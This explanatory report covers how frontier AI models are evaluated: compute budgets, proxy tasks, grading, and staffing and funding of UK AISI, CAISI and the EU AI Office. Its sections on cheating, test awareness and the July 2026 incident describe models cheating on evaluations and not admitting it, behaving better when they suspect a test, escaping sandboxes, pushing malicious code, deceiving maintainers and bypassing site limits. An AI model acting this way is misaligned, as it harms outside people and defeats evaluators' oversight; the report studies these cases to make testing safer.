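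Other British evaluators can apply for time on the machine. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, from the country's main public research funder, offers projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours over six or twelve months. (A GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models.) The largest award would run about 160 GPUs for a year. Its priorities are scientific fields such as nuclear fusion and medical research, and don't mention safety evaluation. A smaller scheme, described in Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, offers researchers up to 10,000 GPU hours, enough to run 100 GPUs for about four days. That would support a short study of an open-weight model, but not year-round testing.

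### How large a budget is enough

One way to choose a budget is to look at the cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more of the money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. UK AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks and suggest looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

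A thrifty attacker would stop spending at that point. A hostile government might pay far more for one success, so a test that stopped there could miss what such an attacker would achieve.

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) suggests another possible stopping point. It defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than AI, and illustrates it with speeding up the training of a small language model. An evaluator might argue that a model adds little danger beyond that budget, because an attacker would do better to hire people. This argument holds only if the attacker can find experts willing to help, and one of the main worries about AI is that it could help people who can't find such experts.

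### Spending less

Evaluators can save computing by stopping a test once the result is precise enough. UK AISI released a free tool for this, optstop, in August 2026. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that a normal test repeats every task a fixed number of times, even when the result is already clear. Optstop instead keeps recalculating a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops the test when the interval is narrower than the evaluator's target, or when more data no longer narrows it. With a target of five percentage points, for example, an interval from 81% to 85% would be narrow enough.

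*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested the tool in nine settings, most with 200 questions asked ten times each. The tool would have cut between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the final scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. However, these were short questions from public benchmarks. Pilditch expects smaller savings when there are fewer tasks or repeats, as there usually are in expensive tests. For example, a cyber range test with ten attempts has few runs to cut.

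Stopping early is most dangerous when success is rare. A model that completes an attack once in a hundred attempts has about a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row. An evaluator would need about 300 straight failures to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. For one task, those runs would cost about $3,000 at $10 each, or $60,000 at $200 each. Optstop requires much more evidence when the measured rate is below 1%, but none of the nine main settings had a rate that low, so Pilditch had to check this safeguard separately.

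Evaluators could also use short runs to forecast the results of longer ones. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens, 36% with 5 million and 42% with 10 million. Each doubling adds six points. Going from 10 million to 50 million takes about 2.3 doublings, so the forecast for 50 million is 56%.

Such a forecast fails if the curve flattens, as it did on HealthBench, or if a task can't be completed below some minimum number of tokens. If a model never completes The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, evaluators can't tell from that whether it could with 50 million, although counting completed steps would help. UK AISI says it is still developing forecasting methods. Results from past models are also an imperfect guide, since UK AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

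In *Pretraining Scaling Laws*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict an expensive model's success rates from those of cheaper models. Two of their three methods use the amount of computing or data used in training, which outsiders rarely know for closed models, so developers are better placed to use these methods.

Testing in tiers saves the most money. If an evaluator ran the 50-million-token tests on all 30 models and the smaller billion-token design on only the five most worrying, the total cost would be between about $1 million and $3.2 million a year. Running that design on all 30 would cost $2.7 million to $16 million.

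Ranking models by their low-budget scores could select the wrong five. Newer models gain the most from large budgets, so a dangerous new model could rank below an older one that has already reached its limit. It would be safer to choose partly by how steeply each model's score rises with budget, and to give a longer test to any model that is still improving quickly when the first test ends. UK AISI is working on a similar idea, a "minimum informative budget", which would involve checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks.

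The deepest tier has a different weakness, which is that evaluators can't feasibly repeat its tests hundreds of times. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends a few long, realistic tests of this kind, in which people can step in to fix incidental problems such as a broken server. One success proves that a model can do something, but a model that succeeds one time in twenty could easily fail every one of a handful of attempts.

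## Designing tests that are valid and safe to run

A larger token budget doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, and it gives a capable model more time to do something harmful. Test designers therefore have to make sure that the test is valid, meaning that its result supports the conclusion people will draw from it, and that running it doesn't hurt anyone.

### From a threat to a task

An evaluator starts with a particular way a model could cause harm, then builds proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful activity. *Declare and Justify* (2024) gives these as the first steps in evaluating an existing model. Suppose criminals with modest skills could use a model to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The evaluator breaks the attack into stages, such as getting into the network, spreading through it and disabling the backups, and asks people who investigate such crimes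 where most gangs fail today. If gangs usually get in but can't reach the backups, the tasks should concentrate on the backups. A quiz about malware would be easier to make, but a good score wouldn't show that the model could help with that stage.

What a proxy task proves depends on how hard it is compared with the real attack. If the task is an easier version of a stage that no attacker can skip, and a well-elicited model still fails it, the model probably can't carry out the attack. If the task is at least as hard as the real thing, success is evidence of danger. Many tasks fall in between and support neither conclusion. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to others. If a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, an evaluator can predict its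 score on more questions of the same kind, but not how well it would carry out a cyberattack on a hospital.

Evaluators also need human results to interpret a model's score. Comparing a model with experts shows whether it could replace them, while an uplift study shows how much it helps novices. Experts are expensive, so evaluators often have only a few results per task. Suppose five experts take 4, 6, 8, 10 and 30 hours to finish a task. The mean is 11.6 hours and the median is 8, so the task's length, and any time horizon based on it, depends on which figure the evaluator picks. If a sixth expert gives up after 40 hours and the evaluator leaves that person out, the task will look easier than it is.

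The evaluator then tunes the prompts, tools and token budget on practice tasks before running the real ones.

### Scoring and reading transcripts

Cyber tasks are easy to score because they usually end in a "flag", a hidden string of characters that the model should be able to get only by completing the attack. Software can check the flag instantly. A plan for a laboratory experiment has no flag, so experts have to write a marking guide, which they or another AI model must then apply.

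An AI grader's mistakes matter most when real success is rare. If p is the true success rate, f is the share of bad answers that the grader passes and m is the share of good answers that it fails, then

measured rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If the true rate is 5% and f and m are both 10%, the measured rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate. An evaluator can correct for this by solving the equation for p, but only after experts have marked enough answers to estimate f and m. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* work includes a statistical framework for checking automated graders.

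An institution also has to review the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did, to find out why it failed or how it succeeded. There are far too many for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet and done harm. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million would have needed more than 400 working years.

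Automated reading can also miss incidents. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found the three break-ins described above but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. One of those runs contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to show METR, and only then ran the larger search.

| Step | What software can do | What needs scarce experts |
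|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | Collect past incidents and research | Judging what stops real attackers, sometimes from classified information |
| Building tasks | Generate variants and set up simulated networks | Designing a realistic task and showing that it can be solved |
| Human baseline | Time and record the work | Doing the tasks |
| Elicitation | Try many prompts, tools and budgets | Recognising when a model is failing for a fixable reason |
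| Scoring | Check flags and apply a marking guide | Writing the guide and marking a sample by hand |
| Reading transcripts | Search every run and flag suspicious ones | Deciding what the flagged runs mean |

Software does most of the repetitive work, so running a finished test on each additional model takes little expert time. Building the test and interpreting surprising results still take a lot.

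### Outgrown tests

Evaluators can run out of tasks hard enough to set an upper bound on a model's ability. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper bound quickly (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR couldn't set an upper bound and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of a small amount of information from Anthropic.

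METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, together with a questionnaire Anthropic filled in and an interview with a researcher. The conclusion may well be right, but one task is weak evidence for it, and the rest of the evidence came from the company under assessment. Developers also lack adequate tests. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had hit their ceiling by August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report.

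Models can outgrow a test well before any of them scores 100%. If six of a hundred tasks are broken, a perfect model scores 94%, and an evaluator who doesn't read the failed runs may mistake the missing six points for a weakness in the model. Reading failures can also provide useful information when models have nearly outgrown a test. METR saw Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions on difficult tasks and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. These qualitative observations help explain why METR doubted that the model could reliably run research projects lasting several weeks.

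### Leaked answers and cheating

A model may have seen a test's answers in training, or it may look them up during the test. Private questions help with the first problem until somebody publishes them or a company keeps a record of them. Evaluators can check for memorization by writing new tasks of the same difficulty. If a model scores 80% on the old set and 55% on the new one, memorization probably explains much of the gap. Writing new tasks takes more expert time, and the new set is useful for this check only until it leaks too.

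UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes several kinds of cheating by models, including looking up answers, attacking machines that weren't part of the exercise, and probing the test software for the solution. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the task to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. It found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and every model it checked tried to cheat unprompted at least some of the time.

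Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. UK AISI thinks the details of a model's training affect cheating more than its capability does. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the next model will cheat as often as the last one, even if both come from the same developer.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when UK AISI asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7, which can vary how much reasoning it writes before each action, rarely wrote any before the actions that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

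UK AISI found the cheating attempts with an AI monitor that it had tested against known examples. The monitor can still miss cases, so its counts are lower bounds. For published capability results, UK AISI staff also read transcripts by hand, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Reading transcripts makes the scores more trustworthy than those of a leaderboard that only counts correct answers, but it is slow and gets harder as models find less obvious shortcuts.

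Correcting for cheating doesn't always recover a model's true score, because evaluators often can't tell from the transcript whether the model would have solved the task honestly. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Models that recognise a test

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, but a model that recognises a test may also make itself look better behaved. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

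Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 100 tests of its behaviour. If it acts the same whether or not it suspects a test, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3% of such situations. But if it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one 96 times, only the other four runs are informative, and four clean runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate as high as 53%. The 100 transcripts are the same in both cases, and the evaluator usually doesn't know which case applies.

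The truth is probably somewhere between the two, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without being sure of it or acting on it. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier* summarised a 2025 experiment in which researchers altered the written reasoning of OpenAI models. Removing the models' awareness of being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such awareness lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness reduced covert actions in those tests but didn't eliminate them.

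Nobody has published a similar estimate for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its automated audits and found that, in 43% of transcripts, recognising a test seemed to shape a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's system card gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The 43% can't be compared directly with UK AISI's 96%, because the tests were different and Anthropic counted only cases where awareness appeared to affect what the model did.

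The same doubt applies to reassuring results from other tests. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but said it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected that they were being evaluated.

Bad behaviour in a test is better evidence than good behaviour, even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed one of UK AISI's cyber tests in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence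 of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that can convince itself that a real person is simulated could also do so outside a test.

Evaluators can try to remove clues that a model is being tested, but there are many of them. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to see what it could learn. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of UK AISI's research. A more dependable approach is to run the same scenario with stronger and weaker clues and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the evaluator knows not to trust results that show no problems.

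### UK AISI's July 2026 incident

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the test in which AI agents acted against real people, the incident that led UK AISI to pause its riskiest cyber work. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff were comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs in all. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. One maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

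Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took no such actions in their 44 runs. Open internet access, which had compromised containment, also let one agent leave public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Because the runs influenced one another, these results don't establish that Mythos 5 takes such actions in about a fifth of runs.

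UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff started reviewing the run within minutes, and within about an hour of discovery they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, had set off a general security alarm. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the test itself, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might have carried on for longer.

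Several design choices made the incident possible. UK AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and it ran the models without their cyber safeguards, as it usually does in cyber tests. The instructions didn't tell agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That mistake doesn't fully explain the incident, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

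UK AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had already had a warning, which it described in a report on cheating published a week before the incident. In an earlier cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to complete, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's test infrastructure. UK AISI responded by making its own systems more secure, which did little to protect anyone else an agent could reach online.

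By 1 October the UK AI Security Institute had made its three promised changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. The institute also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it in the intended way.

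These changes are sensible, but they came after an incident that could have caused damage. UK AISI had relied on a stranger's caution to stop malicious code that its own test had produced.

### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic had a related problem in its own testing. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

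*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. This step is drastic, but it protects the public while Anthropic works out which tests can safely go back online. It can't prevent Claude from acting similarly when employees use it for ordinary work, where some of the reported behaviour took place.

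### What realism costs

Most of the conditions that made UK AISI's test dangerous also helped make it valid. Real attackers have internet access, and many will try to bypass a model's filters. An easy task would have revealed little about the strongest models. An evaluator who removes all these conditions gets a safe test that may badly underestimate what a model can do.

A test can keep some realism without an open internet connection. An evaluator can put copies of common hacking tools inside the sandbox, along with simulated websites and simulated people. If the model needs a tool that is missing, its score will be too low, so the evaluator should report it as a lower bound. Allowing connections to only a few approved sites is still risky. GitHub, where programmers share code, is an obvious place to fetch tools, but much of the July activity took place there. A read-only copy would be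 safer.

Behaviour is harder to test in a closed environment. A simulated internet is likely to contain more clues that it isn't real, and a model that spots them may behave better than it would elsewhere. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in simulations of the July incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. Running the test on the real internet might settle the question, but it would be irresponsible.

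Telling a model not to contact anyone outside the exercise should make a test safer, but the evaluator then learns less about whether the model would have left outsiders alone without being told. The best solution is to test capability and behaviour separately. A capability test can state every limit plainly, because it measures whether the model can complete the task. A behaviour test can leave limits unstated if it runs in a simulation with no way to reach real people. Running separate tests would take more work, and models might still recognise the simulation.

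### The minimum for a safe test

Evaluators first need an isolated test environment. UK AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate their test environments. By default, the environment should connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside it. Evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for a way out under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

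Isolation can fail. In July, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed environment. Evaluators therefore also need live monitoring, because reading transcripts the next day would have been too late to stop that escape. The monitor should be given the test's limits, track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model exceeds those limits. Anthropic's monitor can block an action before it happens and alert a person.

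Monitors are not dependable enough to replace isolation. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Blocking outgoing traffic does not depend on anyone being able to follow the model's reasoning.

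Before giving a model a task, someone should confirm that the task has a permitted solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for solutions that aren't permitted. For a range with no planted attack route, such as Zero Energy, experts may have to find a successful attack themselves. For the wording of tasks, Anthropic recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" over statements such as "You do not have internet access". In all four of its break-ins, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online. Anthropic's preliminary view was that the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

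An evaluator also needs an incident plan that says who can stop a test, how to cut off the machines and whom to warn. UK AISI handled this well. Its staff stopped all related evaluations, restricted internal access to the most capable models, reviewed every run and contacted the people affected. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. A plan is of little use if incidents go undetected, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in.

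Finally, outsiders should review serious incidents, since an evaluator has the same interest in defending its test as a developer has in defending its model. UK AISI said in August it intended to have METR review its incident. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was planning its own METR review and that METR had already investigated OpenAI's incident. METR is a good choice for all three, but its capacity is limited.

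## Staff, budgets and the time it takes to build a team

METR's limited capacity is part of a wider shortage. Few people can design a hard test, get a model to perform at its best and interpret the results, and most of the organisations that employ them, apart from the developers, are small.

### Current resources

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best funded, with a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its website. These figures are undated, but the website listed Beaumont as interim director at the time, so they probably come from late 2025 or early 2026. In August 2025, UK AISI had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It also has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

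CAISI has much less. It received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The budget agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "up to" $10 million, so that is a ceiling. IFP's figure is about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so CAISI is probably back to about $10 million. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put that at about one-eighth of the British budget. IFP estimates that a technical post costs about $350,000 a year in all, so $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing.

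Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A second unit handles regulation and compliance. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two units together had 71 people around the start of August, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts to open in 2027. These people supervise companies, and few of them may ever run a test.

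Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a private nonprofit, to promote outside audits. It had raised $7.5 million at its launch and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. If the $13 million is for two years, that is about $460,000 per person per year, somewhat more than IFP's figure. METR and Apollo, also private, have each assigned a six-person team to a developer, which gives some idea of their size.

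| Body | Money | People | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year | About 250, including about 90 technical staff; later more than 100 technical staff | August 2025; late 2025 or early 2026 |
| CAISI | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan | $10 million would pay for about 28 technical posts | Fiscal 2026 |
| AI Office | €46.5 million at the start | More than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit | 2024 for the money; mid-2026 for the staff |
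| METR | No comparable figure | Six inside Anthropic | October 2026 |
| Apollo Research | No comparable figure | Six assigned to OpenAI for four months | November 2026 |
| AVERI | $7.5 million raised of $13 million sought | 14 planned | Early 2026 |

UK AISI's technical staff, the AI Office's safety unit and the posts that CAISI's appropriation could fund come to about 170 people. Adding METR, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, Transluce and similar groups probably brings the number of full-time specialists outside AI developers to a few hundred. Any new institution would have to hire many of its senior people from that group or from the developers.

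### What a fully equipped CAISI would cost

In May 2026 IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. For $26 million a year, a limited CAISI could write baseline standards and run core tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks. For $84 million, a fully equipped CAISI could run a much wider set of tests more often and work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects.

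IFP bases its estimate on a cost of about $350,000 per post. It gets this figure by multiplying a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025, by 1.8, which is roughly NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries.

IFP divides the work into four workstreams, which together would cost $52 million. Bringing AI expertise into government would cost $3.5 million, developing evaluations and standards $24.6 million, monitoring AI and running the evaluations $13.7 million, and international standards, work with industry and sharing findings $10.2 million. If the full $52 million pays for staff, it is enough for about 150 technical and policy posts.

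IFP also adds one leadership or support employee for every six to ten technical staff, and 10% for other overhead. It then adds 10% of the resulting total for contracting and grants and 8% of the same total for computing. The table shows these steps in millions of dollars for both ends of the support-staff range.

| Step | One support post per ten | One support post per six |
|---|---|---|
| Four workstreams | 52.0 | 52.0 |
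| Support staff | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Other overhead (10%) | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Contracting and grants (10%) | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Computing (8%) | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Total, before rounding | 74.2 | 78.7 |

The result is $5 million to $10 million short of IFP's $84 million total. To reach that total at these rates, CAISI would need about one support post for every four others. IFP has published a more detailed spreadsheet, which may explain the gap. It also isn't clear whether $84 million is a minimum or a maximum, since IFP writes "at least" in its summary and "up to" in its appendix.

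The $26 million is harder to check because IFP's text gives subtotals only for the full version. If the same percentages apply, $26 million would fund about 57 staff at a limited CAISI, roughly 50 of them outside support roles.

IFP may allow for too few support staff at CAISI. It assumes one support post for every six to ten technical staff, which it says is in line with UK AISI and METR. But in August 2025 UK AISI had 90 technical staff and about 160 other staff. Many of the 160 presumably worked on policy, which IFP counts within its workstreams, so the two sets of figures may be compatible.

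IFP's $84 million estimate is close to UK AISI's budget, about $89 million at the exchange rate Transformer used. The similarity only weakly supports the estimate, because IFP used UK AISI's staffing as one of its benchmarks. The American body would also have fewer staff for a similar budget, between 160 and 190 people.

The two workstreams that build and run evaluations make up 74% of the $52 million. The same share of the full $84 million would be about $62 million, including some work on standards. The workstream that runs tests has about 39 posts. The earlier example of deep tests on twenty models needed about six teams for a full year. Thirty-nine people could form six teams of six, but only if none of them did the monitoring of foreign AI that the workstream is also supposed to cover. The budget therefore looks roughly right for regular deep testing of frontier models, with little to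 spare.

### How long tests last and what computing costs

IFP expects most of CAISI's early technical work to go into building tests. It says these can then run "for many years before needing major updates", so CAISI can hire engineers early and later move them to other work, such as running the tests.

In 2026, models became too capable for Zero Energy and METR's hardest software tasks to measure their limits, so a government that wants to know the limits of the newest model needs new tasks all the time. Easier tests remain useful for tracking trends or checking weaker models. Some of what engineers build also lasts. UK AISI released Inspect, its testing platform, by May 2024 and still offers it to other researchers.

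This doesn't necessarily make the $84 million too low in the first year, because it already includes about 70 posts for developing evaluations and standards. But if those people have to keep developing them in later years, they can't move to running tests, and CAISI would need new posts whenever it wanted to test more models. It would also have to treat development as an ongoing cost.

IFP's other questionable assumption is that computing is cheap. It allots eight per cent of the base to computing, which is $5 million to $5.7 million a year for the full version and about $1.8 million for the limited one. In July 2026, UK AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

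Whether $5 million is enough depends mainly on the token budget. By the earlier estimates, CAISI could afford 50 million tokens per attempt for every model, and much longer runs for the few most worrying ones. It couldn't afford a billion tokens per attempt for every model on a full set of tasks. Developers sometimes provide free use of their models, as OpenAI did for METR, but a government that relied on this would let developers decide how thoroughly it tests their models.

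The limited version is much tighter. Its $1.8 million would cover the 50-million-token tests at their average cost but not at their maximum, and the same money also has to pay for the machines that host simulated networks. Computing is a small share of IFP's budget mostly because staff are expensive. That share would have to rise if CAISI wanted to test more models without hiring many more people.

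The estimate also relies on work outside CAISI. IFP expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risks, and leaves most tests of general ability to industry. If those departments can't spare the people, CAISI would have to find them itself. IFP says its staffing estimates for research on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack are conservative, and that a much larger team could still do useful work in these areas.

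### American funding for 2027

Congress had not settled CAISI's budget for fiscal 2027 by early December 2026, although the fiscal year began in October. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that temporary funding expires on 11 December and that negotiations are continuing. Agencies on temporary funding generally keep spending at about the previous year's rate, which is about $10 million a year for CAISI.

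The administration asked for $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. IFP's limited version would cost almost exactly the same amount. IFP points out that the administration prepared the request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

The congressional figures for NIST are a poor guide to CAISI's budget. In May, the House proposed about $1 billion for NIST, a cut of $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the Senate bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate figure for CAISI. Since $27 million is less than 3% of either total, Congress could cut NIST's budget and still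 nearly triple CAISI's, or raise NIST's and cut CAISI's.

A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits spending but doesn't provide the money, and this one is lower than the administration's request. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported a higher figure, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have backed the amendment.

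Political support is therefore wider than the amounts suggest. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Obernolte at a hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte repeated that it would probably need close to $100 million a year. But Congress would have to appropriate the money before CAISI could spend it on salaries.

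The administration could also raise CAISI's budget without Congress. NIST's laboratory account is about $1.1 billion, and IFP says about 70% of it is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money. NIST's other laboratories would lose that funding, which would be harder to accept in a year when the House also wants to cut NIST. IFP suggests borrowing staff from other bodies and selling evaluation work to other agencies as smaller stopgaps, but doesn't think they would pay for even a limited CAISI.

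### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer reports that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year in total, while recent AI Office job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000. Low taxes on EU salaries make these offers better than they look, but not competitive. Even the federal salary that IFP assumes is less than $200,000. A government couldn't close the gap by matching the companies. The two testing workstreams in IFP's plan have about 110 posts, and paying $1 million for each would cost more than the whole $84 million budget.

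Public bodies can still hire well. UK AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it can pay more than normal civil service rates. It can also offer access to unreleased models and a chance to influence government, which few other employers outside the developers can match.

H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a little of this flexibility. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let CAISI offer up to 15 experts special pay, capped at the vice president's salary. It could hire other staff on ordinary terms. Fifteen people could lead the main testing teams but couldn't fill them, since IFP's full version has about ten times as many technical and policy posts. Obernolte offered an amendment to let CAISI hire as many experts as it needed, but the committee lists that amendment as withdrawn too.

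Recruitment procedures at the AI Office take several months, and Transformer reports that some applicants take other jobs while they wait. The office can hire only EU citizens, whereas UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical roles. The AI Office also faces pressure to balance nationalities among the 27 member states. The pool of European AI experts is small, and many of them prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

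The AI Office's staffing reflects these constraints. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. By mid-2026 it reported only "more than 140". Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

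*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office's two most relevant units would have about 111 people if the Commission filled all 40 posts it expects in 2027 and nobody left. The office would then need about 50 more over the next three years, which seems achievable. But Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two units should already have at least 200 people between them.

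Public bodies also compete with each other for staff. At least two AI Office employees moved to UK AISI in 2025, and one of the early recruits to the AI Office's safety unit had come from UK AISI. Such moves may put people where they are more useful, but they don't increase the number of people in the field.

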